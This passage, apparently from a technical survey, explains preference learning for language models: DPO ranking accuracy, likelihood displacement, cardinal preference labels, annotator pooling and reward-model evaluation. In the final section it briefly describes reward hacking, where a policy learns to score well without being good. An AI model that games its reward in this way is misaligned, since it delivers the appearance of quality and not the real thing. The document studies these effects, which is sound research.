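The inequality can be used to find difficult pairs before training with little compute, since c depends only on the reference model. The most extreme examples in Chen and colleagues' paper come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. In one, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. At β = 0.1, the loss would have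 to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse the order. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, up from 0.693 at the start.

### What the policies actually ranked

To see how common wrong rankings were, Chen and colleagues tested publicly available models on samples of 1,000 pairs or rankings from each of six preference datasets. The models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, all widely used in early 2024. Most of the preference-trained models had a policy ranking accuracy below 60% on most of the datasets. On the HH-RLHF test set, their accuracies were about 46% when measured with whole-response probabilities.

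Preference training barely changed the rankings. On Alpaca Farm, a set of instructions with several human ratings per pair, Tülu 2's accuracy was 41.9% before DPO and 42.1% after. Zephyr's went from 41.5% to 42.1%. These changes are more informative than the absolute levels, because response length affects both versions of a model in much the same way.

The scores fall below the 50% expected from guessing in large part because annotators tend to choose longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy from the average probability per token, which raised most models' Alpaca Farm scores to between 50% and 56%. They warn that this correction may have little practical meaning, since nobody knows how to sample text from length-adjusted probabilities.

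Two other features of the datasets affect the headline figure. One dataset of synthetic instructions gave much higher scores, from about 66% to 80% without length adjustment and above 90% for many models with it. UltraFeedback and StackExchange have more than two responses per prompt, and a model succeeded only if it reproduced the entire order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. The UltraFeedback scores of 1% to 4% are poor, but they aren't comparable with pairwise accuracies.

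Chen and colleagues then compared four of the models with the ideal policy from their formula. They used Alpaca Farm because its four ratings per pair let them estimate α. As they did not know β for every model, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result. The shortfall ranged from 19 percentage points, for Gemma with length adjustment, to 59 points for Llama 2 Chat without it. This "alignment gap" probably overstates how badly training worked. The ideal policy has learned the true preferences on the test pairs, but the public models may never have trained on them, so the gap includes any failure to generalise to new prompts.

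In a controlled experiment that removes that ambiguity, the team trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 pairs from the training data. When Pythia 2.8B's loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because the margins of correctly ranked pairs had grown. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the held-out loss had begun to rise, when the model was overfitting.

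This is strong evidence that DPO loss can fall without the rankings being corrected, but weaker evidence that the resulting model is bad. A policy spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible long answers, so each one is improbable. A model could give a helpful paragraph of advice in 99 conversations out of 100 and still assign more probability to "You're welcome." than to the particular paragraph in the dataset. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to examine training, not to judge quality. They acknowledge that all their own training runs used a single dataset and that their theory describes only the pairs in the training data.

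### When win rate and ranking accuracy part

Ranking accuracy does not measure response quality, but Chen and colleagues tested whether it tracks quality during DPO training. They sampled 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at successive points in training and asked a GPT-4 judge to compare them with responses from the reference model. Early on, win rate and policy ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the policy's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test data was still improving at that point, so the usual sign of overfitting, a rising test loss, was absent.

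The team then varied the reference model's weight in the loss by multiplying the reference gap by a factor γ, where γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO and γ = 0 removes the reference model. Smaller values make it easier to reverse a wrong ranking because they shrink the gap that training has to overcome. The team tested nine values from 0 to 2, and ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when γ was 1.25 or higher. Policies that had moved far from the reference model again had higher ranking accuracy but lower win rates.

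Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model had before preference training, but their experiment does not test this directly. It does show that ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions within a single training run, so a researcher who picked the version of the model with the best ranking accuracy could pick one that writes worse responses.

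As remedies, they suggest stronger reference models and repeated rounds of training on new responses from the current policy. Pairs of these new responses would at least consist of text the policy is likely to write, so the ranking test would be closer to what users see.

### When both responses become less likely

A policy can rank every pair correctly and still have become less likely to produce the chosen responses. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it falls if both log-probabilities drop and the rejected response's drops more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss.

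Suppose DPO changes the log-probability of the formal notice A from −40 to −45 and that of the casual notice B from −34 to −46. A has lost 5 nats and B has lost 12, so the implicit margin at β = 0.1 is 0.7 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.403. The implicit reward and the policy both rank A higher, so the pair is a success by both kinds of accuracy. But the policy is now about 148 times less likely to write A than before. The probability taken from A and B has gone to other responses, and we can't tell from the pair whether these are formal.

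Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to responses of similar quality, such as another formal version of the notice. Razin and colleagues looked for cases where it goes to worse responses, using prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this with ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 and "No" gained. The change was harmless in other cases, such as when training the same model to prefer "Yes" over "No" mostly moved probability to variants like lower-case "yes".

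Their explanation starts from how a language model chooses a token. The model compares its internal state with each token's vector, and a closer match means a higher probability. A DPO update for this pair pushes the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two vectors share, which plausibly includes their negative meaning. The update then favours any token whose vector points along the remaining difference, even one that means the opposite of "No".

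For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that measures how similar the model's internal states are for the chosen and rejected text. They sorted pairs from two public preference datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different points in the order, and trained models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the group with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Pairs meant to teach a single attribute, such as formality, will often share most of their content, but the close wording of notices A and B would not by itself show that they are a risky pair.

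The most serious result is that training models to refuse unsafe requests can make them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe request from each of two chat models, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell similarly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates instead. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also raised them, but by less.

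This failure differs from the wrong rankings that Chen and colleagues studied. In the experiments on displacement, the chosen response often remained more probable than the rejected one, so policy ranking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, but a test of what the model writes did. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful. They point out that DPO and its relatives have improved many models at following general instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

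### Later explanations of the gap

These 2024 experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and their percentages apply to models of that generation. Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on when DPO and RLHF should differ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share the same optimal policy even when people's preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward exists. But the proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution, and a real network can represent only some distributions.

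*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (ICLR 2026) studies DPO when no policy the network can represent corresponds to the true reward. DPO then converges to the closest available fit, which can reverse the order of preferences and lower the policy's average reward. The result also depends on how often each kind of pair appears in the data. The paper proposes adding auxiliary variables to the loss to move the solution towards the one RLHF would find. Wrong rankings can therefore come from the limits of the network, as well as from stopping training early or from a reference model whose wrong rankings are hard to reverse.

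*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent what it has to learn. The paper also constructs a case with limited data in which the true reward depends on only a few features and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

Changing the loss formula seems to matter less than the inventors of new losses hoped. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur* (2025) compared DPO with several related methods after adding a separate fine-tuning stage and an adjustable β to those that lacked them. Much of the difference in performance then disappeared, and what remained depended mainly on whether a loss compares two responses or scores each separately.

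## What an ordering does not say about the size of a preference

A preference pair records which response was chosen but not how much better it is, and no change to the loss can supply that missing information. Data that only put options in order are *ordinal*, while data that also measure the distances between them are *cardinal*. "The formal notice is better than the casual one" is an ordinal judgement, and "I would pay 50 pence to have the formal notice instead" is a cardinal one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that language models need cardinal data because training involves trade-offs between prompts.

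### Why the best model can depend on sizes

In their example, two models differ on three prompts. A careful model removes a dangerous medical error from its answer to one prompt, an improvement worth 100. A polished model has better spelling and style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. The polished model wins by two prompts to one, but the careful model is better overall by 99.6. If the medical correction were worth only 0.3, the three comparisons would have the same results, but the polished model would be better by 0.1. Its win rate is 67% in both cases, because a win rate also counts every prompt equally.

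Whitfill and Slocum generalise this into a theorem. They start from one person's preferences over whole models, and they take that person to be the developer. The preferences must cover every pair of models, follow a consistent order and contain no sudden jumps. They must also satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing two models in equal proportion with a third does not change which of the two the developer prefers. Under these assumptions, a model's value is a sum over prompts x and responses y:

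U(π) = Σ_x Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y).

A model is *feasible* if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the pretrained model. The theorem states that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can return the best feasible model for every preference and every feasible set.

The proof needs only two feasible models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They give identical comparisons, however many they make, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

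The theorem matters only where training has to make trade-offs. If some feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, orderings would be enough to find it. To show that trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start. But this amounts to a reward accuracy of about 73% on unseen pairs, because every pair starts at a loss of 0.693 and a higher loss means that the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Noisy labels or poor generalisation could produce that accuracy without any trade-off between prompts.

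### What repeated comparisons reveal

The theorem assumes that a person comparing the same two responses always makes the same choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices vary, and their frequencies show how large the preference is. If someone chooses one response with probability p, its reward is log(p / (1 − p)) higher than the other's. In the example above, labellers would choose each stylistic improvement, worth 0.2, about 55% of the time and the medical correction almost always. With enough labels, an algorithm could work out that the careful model is better.

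Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept that if a single person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, many comparisons of each pair would recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. Like the offsets in reward-model scores, this constant does not affect which model is best.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so nobody can observe how often people prefer one to the other. A reward model can partly overcome this by generalising across similar pairs. If 1,000 people each compare a different formal notice with a different casual one and 600 choose the formal version, the model can learn a margin of about 0.4 for such pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that reward differences learned from binary choices often correlate with how quickly people choose, which suggests that these differences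 reflect strength of preference to some extent.

Their other objection, that people choose consistently when a difference is easy to notice even if it matters little, is harder to answer. Suppose one response contains an obvious spelling mistake and another contains dangerous medical advice. People comparing each with a corrected version would choose the correction nearly 100% of the time. Bradley–Terry would treat the two corrections as equally large improvements, because it in effect infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose. More labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Very large differences also can't be measured in practice. At a margin of 10, people would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic number of labels could distinguish a margin of 10 from one of 100.

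### Asking labellers for a price

To measure the size of preferences directly, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and gathered over 25,000 judgements. The prompts and responses came from Anthropic's public dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Labellers ranked two responses and then entered their *willingness to pay*, the most they would happily spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. For part of the data, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported informally that adding these values took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response.

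The values look sensible at the extremes. One labeller gave 6.34 for replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a proper answer to a question about data structures. The value was 0.13 for the more formal and informative of two accurate explanations of "nuclear family".

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model with DPO on the orderings and another on the stated values, and used each model's implicit rewards to predict the values for held-out pairs. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on values. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the values were only noise, or if Bradley–Terry already captured the strength of preferences. But a model trained on values learns their typical size even if the size of each value is unrelated to the pair, whereas DPO does not train a model to match that size. Whitfill and Slocum scaled the values to the spread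 of Bradley–Terry rewards, which reduces this problem. The correlation between predicted and stated values would have been a fairer test.

They also observe that the values cluster more tightly around the centre than in a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model's logistic function describes how often people choose each response *within* a pair, so reward differences across pairs need not follow a logistic distribution.

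### Training on the stated values

Their cardinal version of DPO minimises (m − w)², where m is the margin between the implicit rewards and w is the stated value. Apart from a constant factor, IPO is the special case in which w is one half for every pair. Letting w vary gives more important pairs a larger target margin. At β = 0.1, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a target shift of 2 nats, and a value of 2 to a shift of 20.

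Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. They also made choices and stated values for each prompt. Cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. The result supports the theory, but the team had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising, which may have inflated the difference. Labellers could also have judged the models by adding up the values they had just entered.

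In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the labels. Cardinal DPO was trained on the exact reward differences, and ordinary DPO only on their signs. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher mean reward, with the largest advantage on pairs with large differences. Since the labels contained no human error, the experiment shows what perfect cardinal data could add.

The results with human values are less stable. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each model favoured the preferred response, which appears to be reward accuracy. The weighted columns count each pair in proportion to its stated value.

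| β | DPO | Cardinal DPO | DPO, weighted | Cardinal DPO, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Cardinal DPO never does worse than the other method here, but both do worse than guessing at β = 0.25, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures. In their main run, at β = 0.1, the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. This is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points, which they describe as almost 55% more wins. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

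Where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the preferred response better in substance, cardinal DPO scored higher, at 47.2% against 44.8%, but on differences of style it scored lower, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This trade-off is sensible if style matters less, but the librarian's request was entirely about style.

Stated willingness to pay has its own limits. The labellers did not actually pay, though Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the claim that stated and paid values do not differ greatly. Overstating every value by the same factor would not change which model is best, but exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others could. Each training example had one labeller, and agreement on a small separate set was only about 67%. Dividing each labeller's values by their standard deviation puts the labellers on a common scale but also removes any real difference in how much they care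 overall.

Asking a language model for prices could be cheaper, but its answers need checking too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether the dollar amounts language models state are coherent in size as well as order. It also notes that pairwise choices and numerical scores do not automatically share a scale.

### When annotators want different things

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns one person's preferences, whereas most preference datasets pool the choices of many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the reward model's input omits something that affects the choices, such as the annotator's identity, the fitted rewards rank responses by their *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the average chance that it beats a randomly drawn alternative. The proof assumes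 unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward for each response that can vary freely.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising the pairwise loss gives a higher reward to the response that wins more often. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that the model's predicted win share for that response, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the reward, so a response with a higher actual share must have a higher reward.

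Suppose 60% of the library's annotators like the formal notice A best, then the casual notice B, then a very chatty notice C. The other 40% like B best, then C, then A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C. On average, A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. Minimising the pairwise loss puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's, and A's about 1.24 above C's. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, although 60% choose A.

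If the three pairs are equally common, this reward model's accuracy is 66.7%, while ranking the notices A, B, C would give 73.3%. The lowest loss does not guarantee the highest accuracy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses the same failure, in which Borda-like training can reject an option that beats every other option head to head.

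The result also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. If someone adds a copy of A with a typo, which everyone ranks just below A, A's average rises to 73% and B's falls to 60%. A now has the higher reward, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but its results depend on how the developer measures closeness.

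Borda count can favour a compromise, but it does not measure how much each group gains from one. In the three-notice example, if the formal group valued A over B by 10 and the others valued B over A by 1, A would be better by 5.6 on average. If the formal group's preference were 1 and the others' were 10, B would be better by 3.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention it less, which benefits the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

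They prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such pooled comparisons. The order can be recovered when, roughly, disagreement is random and equally spread across responses. Differences in what people want will often violate this condition, because one group's gain is systematically another's loss.

Pooling comparisons from different people also undermines the argument that repeated comparisons reveal the size of a preference, even if every individual follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(kd), where d is the difference in utility and k measures how sharply choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k.) Suppose also that k = 10, and that about 9% of people get a utility of 1 from response X and nothing from any other, while the other 91% get nothing from X and 0.02 from each alternative.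 The minority nearly always chooses X, and the majority chooses against it about 55% of the time. X therefore wins about half its comparisons, and the data look as they would if everyone were indifferent, yet X's average utility is about five times that of any alternative.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee avoiding a loss of this size. When k is large, even the best method has a worst case in which the best possible average utility is about k/2 times the average utility it achieves. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio is at least about k without a penalty for leaving the reference model, and it can be far higher with one. Typical losses may be much smaller. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, which Haghtalab co-wrote, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

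Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They measured how often reward models preferred a harmful answer when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, meaning one designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% for the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for both. A policy trained on such a compromise can exaggerate it, much as a 60% majority became odds of 58 to 1 in the earlier example.

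Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range signals conflicting aims. Judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

### Richer labels

More recently, researchers have looked for information about strength that is easier to collect than prices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". On held-out data, its models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. The grades are still ordinal, since nothing fixes how many slight improvements equal a significant one, but they would let a labeller mark the medical correction as more important than the spelling slip. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain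 structural assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences in a population.

Decision times can also indicate the strength of a preference. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) builds on a model in which a person accumulates evidence for two options until one reaches a threshold. In this model, stronger preferences lead to faster choices. A population with strong opposing preferences would therefore choose quickly and an indifferent population slowly, even if both split 50–50. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the average preference of a pool of anonymous labellers. However, standard datasets do not yet record decision times, and people may spot a spelling slip faster than a subtle medical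 error, even if the medical error matters more to them.

*GOPO* (2026) instead discards the sizes of the reward model's scores, on the grounds that the training labels were ordinal, and updates the policy using only the rank of each response. This avoids relying on unreliable sizes, but the reward then doesn't reflect that correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling.

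## How well reward-model accuracy predicts the trained model

Developers want an inexpensive way to choose a reward model before running reinforcement learning. They usually compare the models' accuracy on labelled responses, which requires people's choices but no access to a true reward. However, accuracy doesn't measure the size of reward differences, which affects reinforcement learning. How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the reward model.

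### One good response among several

A reward model that gives random scores picks the better response in a preference pair 50% of the time. RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, consists of such pairs. In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most prompts have one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it gives the good one the highest score.

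Random scoring succeeds 25% of the time in this format, because each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest. This is higher than the one in eight chance of winning three independent comparisons at even odds, because all three comparisons here involve the good response's score. If that score happens to be high, the response tends to win all three.

The format also affects the scores. If a reward model that ranks a share p of pairs correctly followed the Plackett–Luce model described earlier, it would pick the good response out of four with probability p/(3 − 2p). An accuracy of 80% on pairs would become 57%, and 90% would become 75%. Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, and describe its data as more challenging. The format alone could account for much of the drop, although its effect would be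 smaller if each model made most of its mistakes on a few hard prompts.

The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The domain closest to steerability tests precise instructions. Each of its 160 prompts ends with a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks which responses obey it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. All 21 leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest in this domain. The best of them averaged 84.1% across all domains but scored 66.3% in this one.

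Another domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers, so it reflects the size of the margins as well as their sign.

### Picking the best of sixteen

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N selection*. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's parameters do not change. Only the order of the scores matters, since scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as 3, 2.99 and 2.98. A reward model that orders every pair correctly is therefore optimal for best-of-N.

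Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in this way. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on demonstrations. The prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction following. Across the reward models, average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

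The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval also correlates weakly with the other six tests, so the weaker result may not reflect a flaw in the reward-model benchmark. Even so, a high average score is a worse predictor of whether the selected responses follow exact instructions than of whether they solve maths problems.

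The result also depended on the language model. When the team sampled from stronger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more of the sixteen responses were correct, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less. Results on the different tests then stopped correlating with one another. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak policy whose responses vary in quality.

Accuracy was also among the best predictors of how well policies did after DPO training in a study by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024). They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines human votes from Chatbot Arena with right and wrong answers to existing tests. To check it, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO once for each reward model and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. The finding fits the best-of-N result, because DPO also uses only the order in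 which the reward model ranks two responses.

### When a good score fails under PPO

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) was one of several early papers to find that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a stronger policy in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found the same when they used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The table groups these reward models by how well they matched the policy. The best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

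| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu 3, with low benchmark scores | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

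The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differed by only about one point. The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and did best at best-of-16 selection, but they barely improved the policy. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

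Malik and colleagues give no correlation for PPO, but their published scores imply a Pearson correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three low-scoring models, it is −0.72. The team deliberately made those three bad by training them on data with reversed labels, and a developer would be unlikely to consider them. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but among the plausible candidates here, higher scores tended to go with worse policies.

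Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to *lineage*, meaning whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same post-trained model. The mismatch need not be large, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with a smaller penalty for diverging from the reference model. Only three reward models had a mismatched lineage, and all three came from the same Llama model, so the experiment shows that a mismatch can matter a great deal, but not how often it does. The team advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

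### The same order with a different spread

An accurate reward model can still fail if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes. PPO is a *policy gradient* method, which means it samples responses from the policy and makes those with above-average reward more likely. If all the sampled responses have almost the same reward, PPO has little basis for favouring any of them.

Suppose the policy chooses among four versions of the library notice, and D is an abusive one that it almost never writes. Two reward models both rank them A, B, C, D and give scores from −1 to 1.

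| Notice | Probability under the policy | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| C | 30% | −0.4 | 0.98 |
| D | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a *logit*, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the gradient for a response's logit is

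π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward ).

With the wide reward model, the policy's average reward is 0.23, so A is 0.77 above average and its gradient is 0.154. With the narrow one, the average is 0.989, so A is only 0.011 above it and its gradient is 0.0022, which is 70 times smaller. After one update with a step size of 1, A's probability rises from 20% to 23.3% with the wide reward model and to 20.05% with the narrow one. Both reward models have 100% accuracy. D's score already gives them the same overall range, so rescaling them to match would not remove the difference.

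Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the *reward variance*, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's average reward. It is 0.24 for the wide reward model and 0.00005 for the narrow one. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true one.

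They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model leads to faster training because it scores a single excellent response far above everything else, even though it orders the rest badly. This second proof assumes that every response has its own logit and that training uses exact gradients, whereas real methods estimate gradients from samples. It shows that accuracy alone cannot guarantee fast learning, but not that learning from accurate reward models is usually slow.

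To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of *on-policy* pairs, whose responses came from the initial policy, and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences in true reward between responses without changing the responses' order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances.

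| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward did worse than one of the learned reward models. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

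These correlations come from only six reward models, and the perfectly accurate but compressed one strongly influences them. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with progress. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together down the table, so those five cannot show which of the two mattered. Only the compressed model separates them, and it shows that ranking responses perfectly is not enough for fast learning.

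Accuracy matters more over longer training. A policy trained on an inaccurate reward model eventually learns to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and the true reward levels off or falls. Policies trained on the more accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the initial policy.

Reward variance depends on the policy's outputs, so the same reward model can work well for one policy but not for another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the best reward model depended on the initial policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in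 true reward.

### Mistakes that help

Accuracy also penalises every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward-model errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on policy-gradient training.

Suppose the policy produces an excellent notice, with a true reward of 1, only 1% of the time. It produces a passable notice, with a reward of 0.8, 30% of the time, and many poor notices with a reward of −1 share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the gradient is 0.014 for the excellent notice's logit and 0.372 for the passable one's, about 26 times as large. The policy therefore moves towards the passable notice first. Once it produces little else, the rewards barely vary and learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning the best response for an arbitrarily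 long time if that response is rare enough at the start.

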